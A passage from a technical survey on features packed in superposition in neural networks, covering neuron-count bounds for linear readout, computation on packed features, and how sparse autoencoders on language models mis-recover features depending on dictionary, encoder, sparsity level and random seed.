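The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes. Overlapping directions can still have good probes, so proving that some directions overlap is not enough. The proof instead uses the table BᵀA, which lists the response of every probe to every feature. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d because there are only d neurons. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any group of about m/(4k) features contains an interfering pair, in which one feature changes the other's probe reading by more than ε/k.

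In a graph with one point per feature and a line between each interfering pair, every group of m/(4k) points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, the graph then has so many lines that some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If those k features are active together, their contributions add up to more than ε, so the probe fails.

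### Why a bias and an activation function help little

A neuron in the next layer can also add a constant, called a bias, and apply an activation function. Garg and colleagues show that this doesn't change the order of the lower bound, provided the function is increasing. If the neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is active, the weighted sum must already be higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it, because an increasing function preserves order. The proof of the lower bound also works for on-or-off features whose probes only have to separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it.

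Conversely, a linear probe with an error below 1/2 separates inputs with the feature on from those with it off, since it returns more than 1/2 for the first group and less for the second. The bias and activation function can turn this approximate reading into an exact answer, but they don't allow many more active features. This result covers one-step decoders. A decoder with several steps could estimate the strongest features, subtract their contributions and read the rest more accurately.

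### Neurons needed to read most inputs

The lower bound depends on inputs whose active features all push one probe in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, excludes such inputs from the guarantee by fixing the set of active features before drawing the features' directions at random. The interference on a probe is then a sum of k small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is √(k/d) rather than the k/√d it would reach if all the signs agreed.

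For directions of length 1, the probability that the interference on one probe exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this up over all m probes shows that, without noise, every feature's error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

This grows as k log m instead of k² log m. For a million features (m) with 100 active (k), an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, it gives about 15,300 neurons.

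By the same argument, the second factor of k comes from covering every possible set of active features. There are about e¹⁰¹⁸ ways to choose 100 active features from a million, so covering them all raises the logarithm in the formula from about 19 to about 1,037. If active features always have strength 1, the number of neurons rises to about 830,000. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly proportional to k, and the formula multiplies it by k again.

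A random dictionary with 15,300 neurons fails on some inputs. Two features typically overlap by about 0.008, and 100 randomly chosen active features typically produce interference of about 0.08. But among a million features, the 100 that overlap most with a given feature each overlap with it by about 0.032. If those 100 are active and the given feature is absent, its probe returns about 3.2, more than three times what it returns when that feature alone is active. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in *The Ball and the Box* and prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are again necessary when someone who knows the random dictionary can choose the active features.

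They also calculate the exact limit for typical inputs when features are on or off, directions are Gaussian and all probes share one threshold:

d ≈ k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

This gives about 6,900 neurons in the example. The formula applies in the limit of very large codes, and a Gaussian approximation suggests that about 9,200 neurons are needed for a 1% failure rate at this size. The best threshold is above 1/2 because absent features greatly outnumber active ones and so have more chances to cause an error.

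### The dictionary is random too

The 1% failure probability in Vompa's bound covers the random choice of dictionary as well as the features' values, so it does not guarantee that a particular model's dictionary works for 99% of texts. If inputs are also random and unrelated to the directions, averaging shows only that at most one random dictionary in ten can fail on more than a tenth of inputs.

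A language model learns its directions from text, so they are probably related to which features occur together. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages, co-occurring words often had similar directions. Even slight alignment can matter. If 100 active features each overlap by 0.01 with the direction of a related but absent feature, that feature's probe returns 1, as if the feature were present. Each overlap is barely larger than the typical random overlap of 0.008, but they add up because all 100 have the same sign.

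Vompa tested the theory with 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of d, m, k and ε. When failures were rare, their frequency closely matched a Gaussian approximation. The simulations used random directions and random supports, so they back up the calculation but do not test whether trained networks meet its assumptions. The paper describes the link to language models as speculative. It also cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out sparse decoding in several steps. If they do, their layers may hold features that no single linear map can recover.

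### A million features with 100 active

For this example, the usual formula for sparse optimisation, k ln(m/k), gives about 920 neurons if its unknown constant is 1. The lower-bound formula for linear reading gives 20,000 under the same assumption. These two figures and Vompa's figure of 15,300 describe different things, so comparing them doesn't show that linear reading needs about 22 times as many neurons, or that Vompa's result narrows the gap.

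The first two figures leave out constants, so either could be too high or too low by a large factor. The 920 neurons are meant to allow exact recovery of every input, while 15,300 neurons allow errors of up to 0.5 and some failures. The 20,000 comes from a bound on how many neurons are necessary, and the 15,300 from a bound on how many are sufficient.

The lower-bound theorem does not apply to this example because it requires m to be greater than 5k³/ε², which is 20 million features at an error of 0.5. The proof for on-or-off features uses the same theorem about rank and requires more than about four million features.

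*Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a simpler argument for a minimum with explicit constants. If an m × m table of probe responses has ones on the diagonal and rank at most d, its diagonal adds up to m, so its squared entries add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal accounts for m of this, so the average squared off-diagonal entry is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), the square of the Welch bound on coherence.

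When m is much larger than d, a probe's typical response to another feature is therefore at least about 1/√d for any choice of directions and probes. A uniform error below 0.5 requires the k largest responses of any probe to add up to less than 1 after this scaling. With a million features and k = 100, the average squared response can then be at most 1/k², which requires at least 9,900 neurons.

The table compares these figures with Donoho and Tanner's formulas for basis pursuit.

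| Source of the figure | Decoder | Inputs covered | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| k ln(m/k), constant unknown | Basis pursuit | Every | 920 |
| Donoho and Tanner's formula | Basis pursuit | Most | 1,300 |
| Donoho and Tanner's formula | Basis pursuit | Every | 2,900 |
| Vompa's bound | Linear, error below 0.5 | Most | 15,300 |
| Minimum from average squared response | Linear, error below 0.5 | Every | 9,900 |
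| (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), constant unknown | Linear | Every | 20,000 |
| k² ln m, constant unknown | Linear | Every | 138,000 |
| Vompa's argument applied to all supports | Linear, error below 0.5 | Every, at strength 1 | 830,000 |
| Proof by Garg and colleagues, with its constants | Linear, error below 0.5 | Every | 2.6 million |

The fairest comparison is between decoders that succeed on most inputs to random dictionaries. Linear reading then takes seven to twelve times as many neurons as basis pursuit, depending on whether it needs 9,200 or 15,300. The number needed to guarantee success on every input is much less certain. A specially designed dictionary might need little more than 9,900 neurons, but the proof by Garg and colleagues requires more neurons than there are features. They are mainly interested in inputs with far fewer active features, for which the proof requires fewer neurons.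 With ten active features instead of 100, it requires about 26,000 neurons for the million features.

Success also depends on how it is measured. The R² scores for linear readouts of independent features add up to at most the number of neurons, the same rule that limited two features in one neuron to 1/2 each. For 15,300 neurons and a million features, the average R² is therefore at most 0.015. Yet for random dictionaries, applying a threshold to the readouts identifies all the active features at least 99% of the time. The threshold works because interference is only about 0.08, while an active feature has a value of 1. R² is low because it compares the error with the feature's standard deviation, which is only 0.01 because the feature is active once in 10,000 inputs.

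### Computing with packed features

A layer with d neurons has only d probes, so if d is less than a million, it cannot give each of a million features its own neuron. To compute new features from old ones, it has to work with features that share neurons in both its input and its output. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many neurons this takes. Their main example is a network that computes m′ new features, each on when two particular input features are both on. One output might detect questions in French by combining "French" with "question".

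Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. A million input features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each ordered choice of a million pairs is a different task. Networks for different tasks need different weights, so the weights must hold the roughly 39 million bits it takes to specify one task. If all the weights form a single d × d table with eight bits per weight, d must be at least about 2,200. In general, with a constant number of bits per weight, a network that computes m′ pairs needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound holds however the network decodes its inputs, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

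The requirements for computing therefore grow much faster than those for storing. Going from a million features to a billion raises Vompa's bound for reading by only 36%, but it raises the counting bound for computing, with a billion each of inputs and outputs, about 39-fold.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, with order √m′ · log m′ neurons. The basic technique assigns each output a random set of neurons. Each of the output's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set when it is on, and a bias subtracts 1. The ReLU then leaves 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is. Other outputs use some of the same neurons, which causes stray activity. The network removes it before the next stage by averaging over each set and comparing the result with a threshold. Features that contribute to many outputs need different treatment, because they would activate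 too many sets at once.

This construction works best with very few active features, because allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v · 2ᵛ · log m. For v = 100, the factor 2ᵛ alone is about 10³⁰, so the construction is not useful for the example of 100 active features.

Li and colleagues study a less demanding version, in which every pair of features has its own threshold unit reading the same packed activation. For a million on-or-off features with 100 active, their formula with the best shared threshold gives about 20,600 neurons, three times as many as for reading the features separately. But there would be about 500 billion threshold units, so the result does not show how a layer of ordinary width could compute all the pairs.

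### Why two constructions reach different capacities

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed networks that carry out many steps of sparse on-or-off logic on packed features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their construction handles about d^(3/2) features in d neurons, while Adler and Shavit's handles about d². For 4,096 neurons, that is roughly 260,000 features compared with 17 million.

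Borobia and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible because the networks preserve different things between steps. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a linear readout of each feature must stay close to its true value. Every such readout has errors of at least about 1/√d from other features, and the proof's error-correction layer tolerates errors up to about d^(1/4)/√m. The first quantity is smaller than the second only if

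m < d^(3/2)

Adler and Shavit only need each reading to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The network then replaces the reading with an exact 0 or 1, so errors of size 1/√d do not accumulate.

On this account, d^(3/2) is the limit of one proof, not of neural networks in general. The argument explains the difference but does not establish what capacity other constructions could reach. Borobia and colleagues leave open whether replacing the error-correction layer with some kind of thresholding would raise the capacity of the first construction.

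Capacity is one reason to prefer a construction as a model of real networks, and another is how easily training could produce it. Adler and Shavit credit Hänni and colleagues with showing that networks with random weights are likely to emulate their construction, so training might not have to discover it from scratch. Adler and Shavit's own technique gives each output a set of neurons, and they cite later work that found it in small networks after ordinary training.

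## Sparse autoencoders given new combinations of features

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders to find out which features a language model's activations carry. The encoder usually computes feature values from each activation in one step, as a linear probe does, but the autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary from activations in which some features often occur together and others never do. New texts combine familiar features in new ways, and a useful decoder should still recover them. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether sparse autoencoders can do this. They used artificial data so that they could compare each decoder's output with the true values.

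### Keeping some combinations out of the training data

The researchers mixed m variables into d neurons by y = Ax, with a random dictionary A. On each input, k variables (ten in most tests) had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest were zero. The training data included variables from both halves of the list, but variable 1 occurred only with variables from the first half. In the test data, variable 1 was always active and occurred only with variables from the second half. The task was to tell from each decoder's output whether variable 1 was above 0.5. This was true of half the test inputs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

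The code with three features in two neurons shows what can go wrong. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart, as before, and the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. One weighted sum of the neurons' activities is

y₁ + y₂/√3 = x₁ − x₃

In the training data, at least one of x₁ and x₃ is always zero, so an encoder unit that computes the ReLU of this sum returns exactly x₁ on every training input. But if features 1 and 3 occur together at 0.9 and 0.6, the unit returns 0.3 instead of 0.9. A similar unit for feature 3, which computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁), returns 0 instead of 0.6. In both units, one feature counts as evidence against the other, which was correct throughout training.

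Sparse optimisation on each input does not use such a learned rule. It searches for the nonnegative values with the smallest sum that reproduce the activation. For the activation (0.6, −0.52), these are the true values, (0.9, 0, 0.6). The method can find them because it repeatedly compares its current answer with the activation and corrects it, which a one-step encoder cannot do.

A more powerful encoder does not solve the problem. In a similar code with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the encoder an extra layer of 256 units. It then recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it encoded every input with the withheld pair as one of those training combinations.

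A linear probe can fail in the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, the weighted sum above classifies every training input correctly, but it misses three quarters of the withheld-pair inputs in which x₁ is above 0.5. The paper derives a formula for the error in a version where feature 1's direction is twice as long as the others. At angles of 120 degrees, the formula gives an accuracy of 75% on the withheld pair.

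### The decoders and the main measure

The researchers fitted the linear probe's weights to the true values, which they gave to no other method. A standard sparse autoencoder computes a code h from the activation and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

h = σ(Wy + b)
ŷ = Dh + c

The columns of D are the learned dictionary, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all the weights so that ŷ is close to y while h stays sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested four kinds, which differ in how they select active units:

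- The ReLU kind penalises the sum of the code's values.
- TopK keeps only the k largest values.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit.
- The matching-pursuit kind has no separate encoder. It picks the unit that best matches the activation, subtracts that unit's contribution and repeats the step on the remainder.

Per-input optimisation solves a new problem for every activation:

minimise ½‖y − Dh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

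The number λ sets the penalty on activity. Each step moves h to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks all its values towards zero. The researchers ran this method with the true dictionary and with one learned from the training data. To learn a dictionary, they alternated between finding codes and refitting the dictionary to those codes by least squares, as the companion page *Methods* explains. Variable 1 still had many different partners in training, so the uniqueness theorems for dictionaries give no reason to expect that withholding the other combinations makes the dictionary unlearnable.

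Their main measure matches each true variable with one unit of the code and averages the correlations within these pairs. A score of 1 means the decoder recovered every variable, up to order and scale.

### How much each decoder recovered

The first tests varied the number of neurons, d, with m = 50 to 200 variables and k = 3 to 10 of them active. With the true dictionary, optimisation became nearly perfect once d exceeded about 2k ln(m/k), which is 47 neurons for 100 variables with ten active. With a learned dictionary, it needed somewhat more neurons. The sparse autoencoders also improved with more neurons, but their scores levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even where the theory allows exact recovery.

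The next tests raised the number of variables from 50 to 10,000, with ten active and the number of neurons set by the same formula. Optimisation with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 throughout and was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations. With a learned dictionary, its accuracy was 92% for up to 500 variables, compared with 83% for the linear probe. At 10,000 variables, the score with a learned dictionary fell to about 0.3, but it was about as low on familiar combinations. The sparse autoencoders' codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

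The linear probe's score fell to 0.07 at 10,000 variables, close to what the limit on linear readouts predicts. The formula gives about 140 neurons, so the average R² can be at most about 0.014 and the average correlation at most about 0.12. The probe still ranked inputs with variable 1 above 0.5 ahead of other inputs about 93% of the time. A probe trained for one label can therefore do well even when most variables cannot be recovered by any linear readout.

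These tests used only 5,000 training inputs at every size. With 10,000 variables, each variable was active in only about five inputs, and the dictionary had enough columns to give each training activation its own. The drop at large sizes therefore doesn't show that dictionary learning would fail with more data.

The researchers varied the amount of training data for 100 variables and 47 neurons. The learned-dictionary method scored about 0.5 with 100 training inputs and about 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 inputs, its accuracy on withheld combinations was 88%, compared with 68% for the linear probe. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A shortage of data therefore does not explain the autoencoders' failure at this size.

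### Three reasons for a wrong reading

A decoder can misread a feature for three different reasons:

- The activation does not determine the feature's value.
- The activation determines the value and the dictionary is right, but the decoder misses it.
- The dictionary is wrong, so even a good decoder explains the activation in terms of the wrong features.

The near-perfect results with the true dictionary rule out the first explanation for nearly all inputs in these experiments. Poor results would have been harder to interpret, because ℓ₁ minimisation can fail to recover an input even when the activation determines it.

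To separate the other two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with per-input optimisation. The table gives typical scores with ten active variables and 5,000 training inputs.

| How the code is found | Dictionary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's encoder | Autoencoder's | 0.15–0.4 |
| Per-input optimisation | Autoencoder's | 0.15–0.4 |
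| Per-input optimisation | Learned by alternating steps | 0.75–0.95 |
| Per-input optimisation | True | at least 0.95 |

Starting the optimisation from the encoder's output instead of from zero made no difference after 100 steps, because both starting points lead to the same solution. Correcting the lengths of the dictionary's columns did not help either, so the columns must point in the wrong directions.

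### Whether the dictionary or the encoder is to blame

In the abstract published in the August 2026 conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed encoder. They say that the encoder's error dominates all others, and that per-input optimisation helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they say instead that the dictionary is the limiting factor and that replacing the encoder does not close the gap.

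The two findings are compatible, because replacing the encoder can help without closing the gap. With 5,000 variables and the best λ, it raised the score of some autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the true dictionary allowed about 0.95. The October version also reports that the autoencoders with replaced encoders consistently outperformed the original ones, especially on withheld combinations. Its discussion of the tests that vary the number of neurons still calls the encoder the bottleneck, but those tests compare whole autoencoders with other methods, so they cannot separate the two causes.

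TopK is an exception to the diagnosis in the October version, because most of its loss in the tests with 100 variables came from the encoder. Its dictionary in these tests was good. The average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.93, and optimisation with this dictionary scored about 0.87 on the withheld combinations. But TopK's own encoder scored no more than about 0.45 even on familiar combinations, and only about half the features it activated were correct.

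The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had worse dictionaries, and their encoders were barely selective. With 100 variables, ten of them active, they activated about 90 units. Only about a tenth of those units were correct, which is no better than chance.

With 5,000 variables, neither the autoencoders nor the alternating method learned a dictionary that matched the true directions. Their average cosine similarities were between 0.2 and 0.35. The formula gives about 125 neurons at this size, and matching random directions to the true ones would already give a similarity of about 0.3. The paper is inconsistent about TopK. According to the text, its advantage vanishes in large codes, but according to a figure caption, its similarity is above 0.9 at every size.

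In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) found a similar dependence on the dictionary in an earlier experiment with eight neurons and 16 variables, three of them active. When they supplied the true dictionary, per-input optimisation recovered the variables better than any trained encoder. When every method had to learn its own dictionary, per-input optimisation with an autoencoder's dictionary did about as well as the autoencoder itself. Sparse coding, which also used per-input optimisation during training, scored over 10% higher than the other methods.

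O'Neill and colleagues also prove that a one-step encoder cannot recover every sparse input exactly, even when the activations determine them all. As with linear probes, a ReLU encoder with a random dictionary fails because there are more variables than neurons, so a unit's weights cannot be perpendicular to the directions of all the other variables. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible codes is called the amortisation gap, because one encoder is fitted for all inputs instead of the codes being optimised separately for each input. The theorem does not give the size of this gap on typical inputs.

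### How a poor encoder can spoil the dictionary

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, accept the finding that the dictionary is the bottleneck, but point out that replacing the encoder after training cannot show whether the encoder caused the dictionary's errors. The dictionary changes in response to the codes during training, so if the encoder assigns part of one feature's activity to another, the dictionary is trained on that mistake.

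Their own method replaces the encoder with estimates of the probability that each feature is active. It revises these estimates repeatedly, so a feature becomes less likely once another has accounted for the same part of the activation. They illustrate this with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. On artificial data, this method learned more accurate dictionaries than autoencoders with one-step encoders, and its advantage grew as the features overlapped more. Better decoding explains only part of this advantage, because the method also updates the dictionary differently, which helps with rare features.

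*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the problem to the shared encoder. It reports that several faults of sparse autoencoders, such as units that never become active, became less severe when the researchers relied less on a shared encoder. But changing how training finds the codes also changes the learned dictionary, so this result fits both diagnoses.

In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder's dictionary was still a useful starting point for the alternating method. With 100 variables, starting from TopK's dictionary raised the score from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. Starting from a random dictionary, the method took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Both starting points led to the same final score, so the autoencoder had stopped short of a solution that the alternating method could reach from the autoencoder's own dictionary.

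### Why better reconstruction can mislead

When the true features are unknown, researchers often judge a decoder by how well it reconstructs the activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a per-input method reduced reconstruction error by 15% to 25% compared with the trained encoder, using the same dictionary. The encoder had therefore not found the best-fitting code, but the lower error does not show that the per-input method found the right features.

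In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations of 768 neurons from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, such as a breed of dog within dogs. Matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than other kinds of autoencoder but did not learn the true features. They used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit. A more flexible decoder therefore does not always produce a better dictionary.

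*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran four kinds of autoencoder on the same benchmark. With 100 active units, JumpReLU accounted for 89% of the variance in the activations, but its directions had an average similarity of only 0.50 to the true ones. TopK accounted for 95% of the variance, and its directions had an average similarity of 0.83. The TopK result agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that TopK learned a good dictionary in small codes.

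### Tests on language models

The October version adds experiments with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia-70M, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,048 columns on activations of 512 neurons from 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then tested how well the codes supported classification on eight sets of texts. For Gemma-2-2B, they used activations from layer 12 and dictionaries of 16,384 columns. They count these results as support for their diagnosis. But the tests follow a standard benchmark instead of withholding known combinations, and nobody knows either model's true dictionary. The tests can therefore compare how useful different methods' codes are, but they cannot separate the three kinds of failure as the artificial data did.

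Other tests on language models give mixed results. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 and asked a language model to describe 500 features from each. They scored each description by how well it predicted which words would activate the feature. Per-input optimisation and an ordinary sparse autoencoder both had a median score of about 0.6, while an encoder with one hidden layer had a median of 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the per-input method well.

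Vafaii and colleagues found a clearer advantage for per-input decoding. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of about 524,000 columns, their method detected concepts after about six million training tokens as well as existing autoencoders did after eight billion. Its results kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other methods mostly levelled off.

A decoder may also find information that the language model does not use. Shi and colleagues cite the argument that the model's next layer may be unable to use a representation that requires an iterative solver to decode. O'Neill and colleagues reply that this is too restrictive, because the activations themselves result from many rounds of computation. If the argument cited by Shi and colleagues is right, a one-step encoder that misses a feature may still reflect fairly well what the next layer can use, even though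 the activation determines the feature's value.

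## Sparse autoencoders on language models: how the assumed sparsity changes the features found

Researchers who generate artificial data can give an autoencoder the right number of dictionary columns and let it activate the right number of units. Nobody knows either number for a language model, but anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder on one has to choose both the dictionary size and the average number of active units per token, called L0.

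A TopK autoencoder activates the same number of units on every token. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active units than others. For ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, researchers adjust the penalty on activity until L0, the average number of active units per token, reaches the level they want. L0 and the dictionary size determine how often the average unit is active. With an L0 of 64 and a dictionary of 16,384 units, the average unit is active on 0.4% of tokens, whatever the network represents. So rarely active units are not evidence that the network's own features are sparse.

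### When too few units can be active

If L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary can fit the activations better than the right one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. On average 1.2 features are active, but the autoencoder can activate only one unit per input. If its columns are the true directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. Turning the first column about 34 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.15. Keeping the first column at its true direction and replacing the second with the sum of both features would lower it to zero.

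A more general result has been proved for a simplified TopK autoencoder. If some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder has active units, small changes to the true dictionary will reduce the error, so training moves away from that dictionary. Since TopK uses the same number of active units on every input, that number would have to match the number of active features in the densest input, not just the average.

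In one simulation, five perpendicular features were each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned the true directions. With L0 set to 1.8, it moved away from them even when initialized at them, and the columns for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, this component was negative. Uncorrelated features did not mix. The theorem predicts positive mixing for any features that occur together, so it does not fully explain this pattern.

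The simulation had 20 neurons for its five features, so the mixing does not require superposition. A larger simulation had 50 features, about 11 of them active on average. Many columns were still right at an L0 of 18, but all were wrong at an L0 of 5. At that lower setting, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

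The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoder only 25 columns for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some mixing of features remained even at that L0.

To look for signs of mixing in language models, they measured the average overlap between pairs of dictionary columns, which was lowest at the true L0 in the simulations. In dictionaries of 32,768 columns trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Predictions of text properties from a few units, tested on more than 100 tasks, were also best at an L0 of around 200. Most publicly available autoencoders that report their L0 have values below 100. The overlap curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at ruling out low settings than at finding the right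 one.

If 200 features really are active at once, recovering them may be difficult. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 neurons in the layers studied. For random directions, Donoho and Tanner's theory predicts that basis pursuit can recover most inputs with up to roughly 400 active variables out of 32,768, but only about 140 out of ten million. One-step decoders can handle only about 43 active on-or-off variables out of 32,768, according to the formula by Li and colleagues. Whether an L0 of 200 is plausible therefore depends partly on the total number of features, which is also unknown.

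### Larger dictionaries split and absorb features

In a larger dictionary, a general column may split into several specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for this splitting by predicting a word's first letter from the best single unit and then from the best two. The second unit improved the prediction markedly for the letter L, which suggests that two units shared the feature, but it made little difference for N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

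Splitting may reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but it can also happen when no such distinctions exist. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied data with only two true features, each a cluster of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 columns had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two columns.

In absorption, the problem described earlier with dogs and animals, a specific column takes over part of a general feature and the general unit stays inactive for that part. In an example from Gemma-2-2B described by Shi and colleagues, one unit responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate unit for "short" carried the information about its first letter. Setting that unit to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing any other unit had little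 effect. The network therefore used the information even though the unit that seemed to represent it was inactive. Average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity, but the tests covered only first letters and relied on hand-set thresholds.

A small dictionary has the opposite fault, because it merges correlated features to save columns. Even in a large dictionary, the columns may not be basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, this second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the columns, with about four active units per column.

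### Different random seeds give different dictionaries

Even with every setting fixed, the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They matched the units of the two runs and counted a match as shared if both the encoder weights and the dictionary columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of about 33,000 units for the small model Pythia-160M, and only 30% of about 131,000 units for Llama 3 8B.

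Earlier studies had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of the 3,072 columns in a dictionary. Size may explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. ReLU autoencoders also agreed more than TopK autoencoders.

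In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar column, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares autoencoders with 16,384 units.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
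| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion training tokens. Removing these features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

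The features that TopK autoencoders learn become less stable across training runs as L0 rises, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders have too low an L0. Both findings can be right, because a low L0 may lead every run to learn the same wrong mixture of correlated features.

### Feature shrinking and vanishing

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that even an autoencoder with the right directions generally recovers the features incorrectly. Their model uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder, with no bias terms and no sparsity penalty. If overlapping features form antipodal pairs or polygons, the true directions give the lowest reconstruction error. The autoencoder then computes features the same way the ReLU decoder did in the codes with two features in one neuron and three features in two neurons, so it makes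 the same errors.

In the example of shrinking, the first feature has its own neuron, and the other two share a second neuron as an antipodal pair. When the values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second neuron's activity is only 0.2, and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature seems weaker than the first, although the autoencoder reconstructs the activation exactly. The example of vanishing uses three directions 120 degrees apart. Values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features disappear.

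In both examples the activation doesn't determine the feature values, so no decoder could recover them without further assumptions. Failure to recover them is the autoencoder's fault only when the activation does determine them, as it does for the three directions whenever at least one feature is off.

Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers the true features as the probability that each is active approaches zero. In that limit, nearly every input with any active features has only one, a far stricter condition than compressed sensing requires. The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem does not cover a layer with thousands of neurons and millions of features.

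The paper's simulations used 200 features in 20 dimensions, which is beyond this limit. As the features became sparser, each unit responded to fewer of them. This supports the general trend, but not the paper's broader conclusion that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity levels. That conclusion applies to a particular one-step autoencoder, not to every decoder.

### Whether the network's features are sparse

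If activations were sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, a large enough dictionary should in principle explain nearly all their variance. Engels and colleagues measured the unexplained share for a layer of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for a dictionary of n columns:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This is 31% at 16,384 columns and 22% at about a million, and extrapolating beyond the sizes tested gives a lower limit of 19%. Engels and colleagues suggest that activations include a dense part, which no sparse dictionary can describe well. But some of the error could come from rare features that the autoencoder has not learned, or from a penalty that shrinks the values of the features it has learned.

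The activations are not simply dense noise either. Gao and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, compared GPT-2 activations with structureless Gaussian data of the same dimension. The error fell with dictionary size n roughly as n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 but only as n^(−0.04) for the Gaussian data.

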